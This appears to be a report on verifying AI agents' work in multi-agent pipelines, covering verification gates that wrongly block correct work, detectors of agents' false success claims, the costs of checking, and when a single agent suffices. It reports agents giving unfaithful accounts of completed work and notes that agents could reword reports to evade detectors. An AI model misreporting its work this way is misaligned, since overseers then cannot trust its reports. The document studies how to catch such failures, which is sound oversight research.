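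Human approval of the last step is worth little if the person has only the summary. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem. The manager should therefore see the 20 query results, the list of remaining connections and the result of the test with the database blocked, along with anything still untested.

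### Gates that block correct work

A gate can also reject correct work. Shaikh and colleagues analysed 147 recorded incidents on their platform, and in 12 of them the checks or restrictions obstructed correct work. An agent that meets such a gate may comply, fail again in the same way and use up its whole budget.

In the most expensive incident, a rule allowed an agent to read and change only the files that an earlier diagnosis had named. The defect was in another file, so the agent took 107 turns without making one accepted change. In another incident, a test of the finished application supported only one way of signing in. The services used a different one and correctly refused the test's request. The system sent the work back six times in about an hour, although no repair could have made the test pass.

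An appeals mechanism also caused problems. It once rejected three accurate quotations because it compared them only with the file the agent had named, although the agent had seen others. Another time, an agent's diagnosis was correct, but the mechanism matched it to the wrong file and accepted it, which left no way to make the repair. The researchers think a mistaken approval like this could be worse than a rejection, because after a rejection the agent can still try something else.

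The platform now tests its gates as well as its agents. At start-up it runs 13 gates on work known to be correct, which takes 36 milliseconds, and does not start if any gate rejects that work. The team also damages these samples to check that each gate can still reject something. An agent that asks twice for a file outside its permitted set now gets access, because the diagnosis may be wrong. This happened five times in one run, and one of the files had led to the platform losing a component the day before.

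The team diagnosed its own platform and chose which incidents to record, so the 12 cases don't show how often gates fail. But in most cases the team confirmed the cause by undoing the repair and seeing the failure return, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation after the fact.

The migration could easily have the same problem. If the gate requires new rows in the new database within an hour, a service that writes only at the end of the month would fail even after a perfect move. The manager can look for such mistakes by trying the gate on a service that has certainly moved and on one that certainly has not. Even a fairly accurate gate is likely to send back some correct work in a large job. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct migrations and 19 of the 20 are correct, there is a 62% chance it will reject at least one of them.

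### Detecting false reports automatically

A company might use a model to look for false claims in reports on work that nobody can test with a query. Findings on such detectors seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues report good results for FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, while Advani found that model judges did little better than chance.

FaithDetector splits a report into claims, compares each with the records of the work, and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. Its instructions draw on the researchers' classification of false claims, so it looks for problems such as a test result that belongs to a different version. The published percentages imply these counts for the 2,356 claims in the test:

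| | FaithDetector | Same model with a one-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |

In one case, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simpler request did not. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

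Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen run of the other kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Advani tried five judges and five ways of prompting them, and also gave them the full task specifications. The judges scored at most 0.65 on tau2-bench and 0.54 on AppWorld. They responded to confident closing language on tau2-bench, and to roughly how many actions the agent had taken on AppWorld.

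For a detector that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it doesn't flag. FaithDetector scores about 0.92 on this measure. The same model scores 0.78 with a one-line request, still well above Advani's best judge, so FaithDetector's detailed instructions can't explain all of its lead over that judge.

The tasks differ in ways that probably matter more. FaithDetector checks whether the records support a claim, and the annotators whose labels it has to match used the same records. Advani's judges had to determine from the record of a run whether the final state of the environment was right, which the record may not show. FaithDetector also judges one claim at a time, while a false success concerns a whole run. Advani's paper appeared in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has tested both methods on the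 same reports, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

A much simpler method did better than the judges on Advani's tasks. It counts the words in a run's text, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in false successes. On tasks left out of its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When both methods flagged the same share of runs, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge, and it was about 3,300 times faster. But it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, and it relies on wording, which agents can change.

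Advani recommends using such detectors to decide which runs to examine first, and that is also the safest use of FaithDetector. About one in five claims in its test was unfaithful. If only one in 50 were, 1,000 claims would include 20 unfaithful ones. At the same error rates, the detector would catch about 17 of them and raise about 22 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. It would also pass an honest report that the configuration file contains the new address, because that claim is true.

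### What the checks cost

Suppose that moving a service takes 100,000 tokens and checking it takes 10,000. Checking all 20 services adds 200,000 tokens, or 10%. If the gate rejects one correct migration and the worker repeats it twice, that uses another 200,000 tokens, as many as all the checks combined. Testing the gates beforehand is therefore likely to save more tokens than it uses.

The delay can be short if the checks run as soon as each worker finishes. The one-minute queries then hold up the migration by only about a minute, because most of them run alongside the remaining work. The test with the old database blocked has to wait until the end. Approval by a person may take hours, so it makes sense to ask for it only where a mistake would be hard to undo.

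Human time is often the larger expense, and an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of it a company will need. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. This could happen if one system's errors are easier to spot. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare what a correct result costs, including failed attempts and review.

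Adding agents also increases the work of coordinating them. Kim and colleagues found that teams combining central control with debate took 44.3 turns per task, 6.2 times as many as a single agent, without succeeding more often. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, tokens per agent rose again and the total kept growing. A team of eight may still use more tokens in total than a smaller one.

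### When a single agent is enough

Removing a handover removes a place where a false report can get through. A single agent also has its own search results and error messages at hand. If a task fits into one agent's context, there should be a good reason to use a chain, such as work that has to run in parallel or parts that require different permissions.

If one agent can't do everything, a flatter structure may still help. Wang and colleagues cite a study that deliberately introduced errors into messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%, because in flat teams the correct information could arrive by another path. In the migration, the four team leads only add up messages. Without them, the orchestrator could read 20 check results directly, and software could count them.

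A single agent still writes a report, and the false reports that developers encountered in coding sessions often came from one agent talking to one person. A single agent also can't independently check its own work. An independent check requires at least a worker and a checker who both answer to the manager.

That may be enough for the whole migration if the services are similar. One agent could write a script that moves a service, test it on a minor one, and run it on the rest once the checker approves the result. A mistake in the script would affect all 20 services, but it would probably show up in the first test. But the script would not handle the extra setting on service 14's server, so the checker would still have to issue a test invoice there and query every other service.
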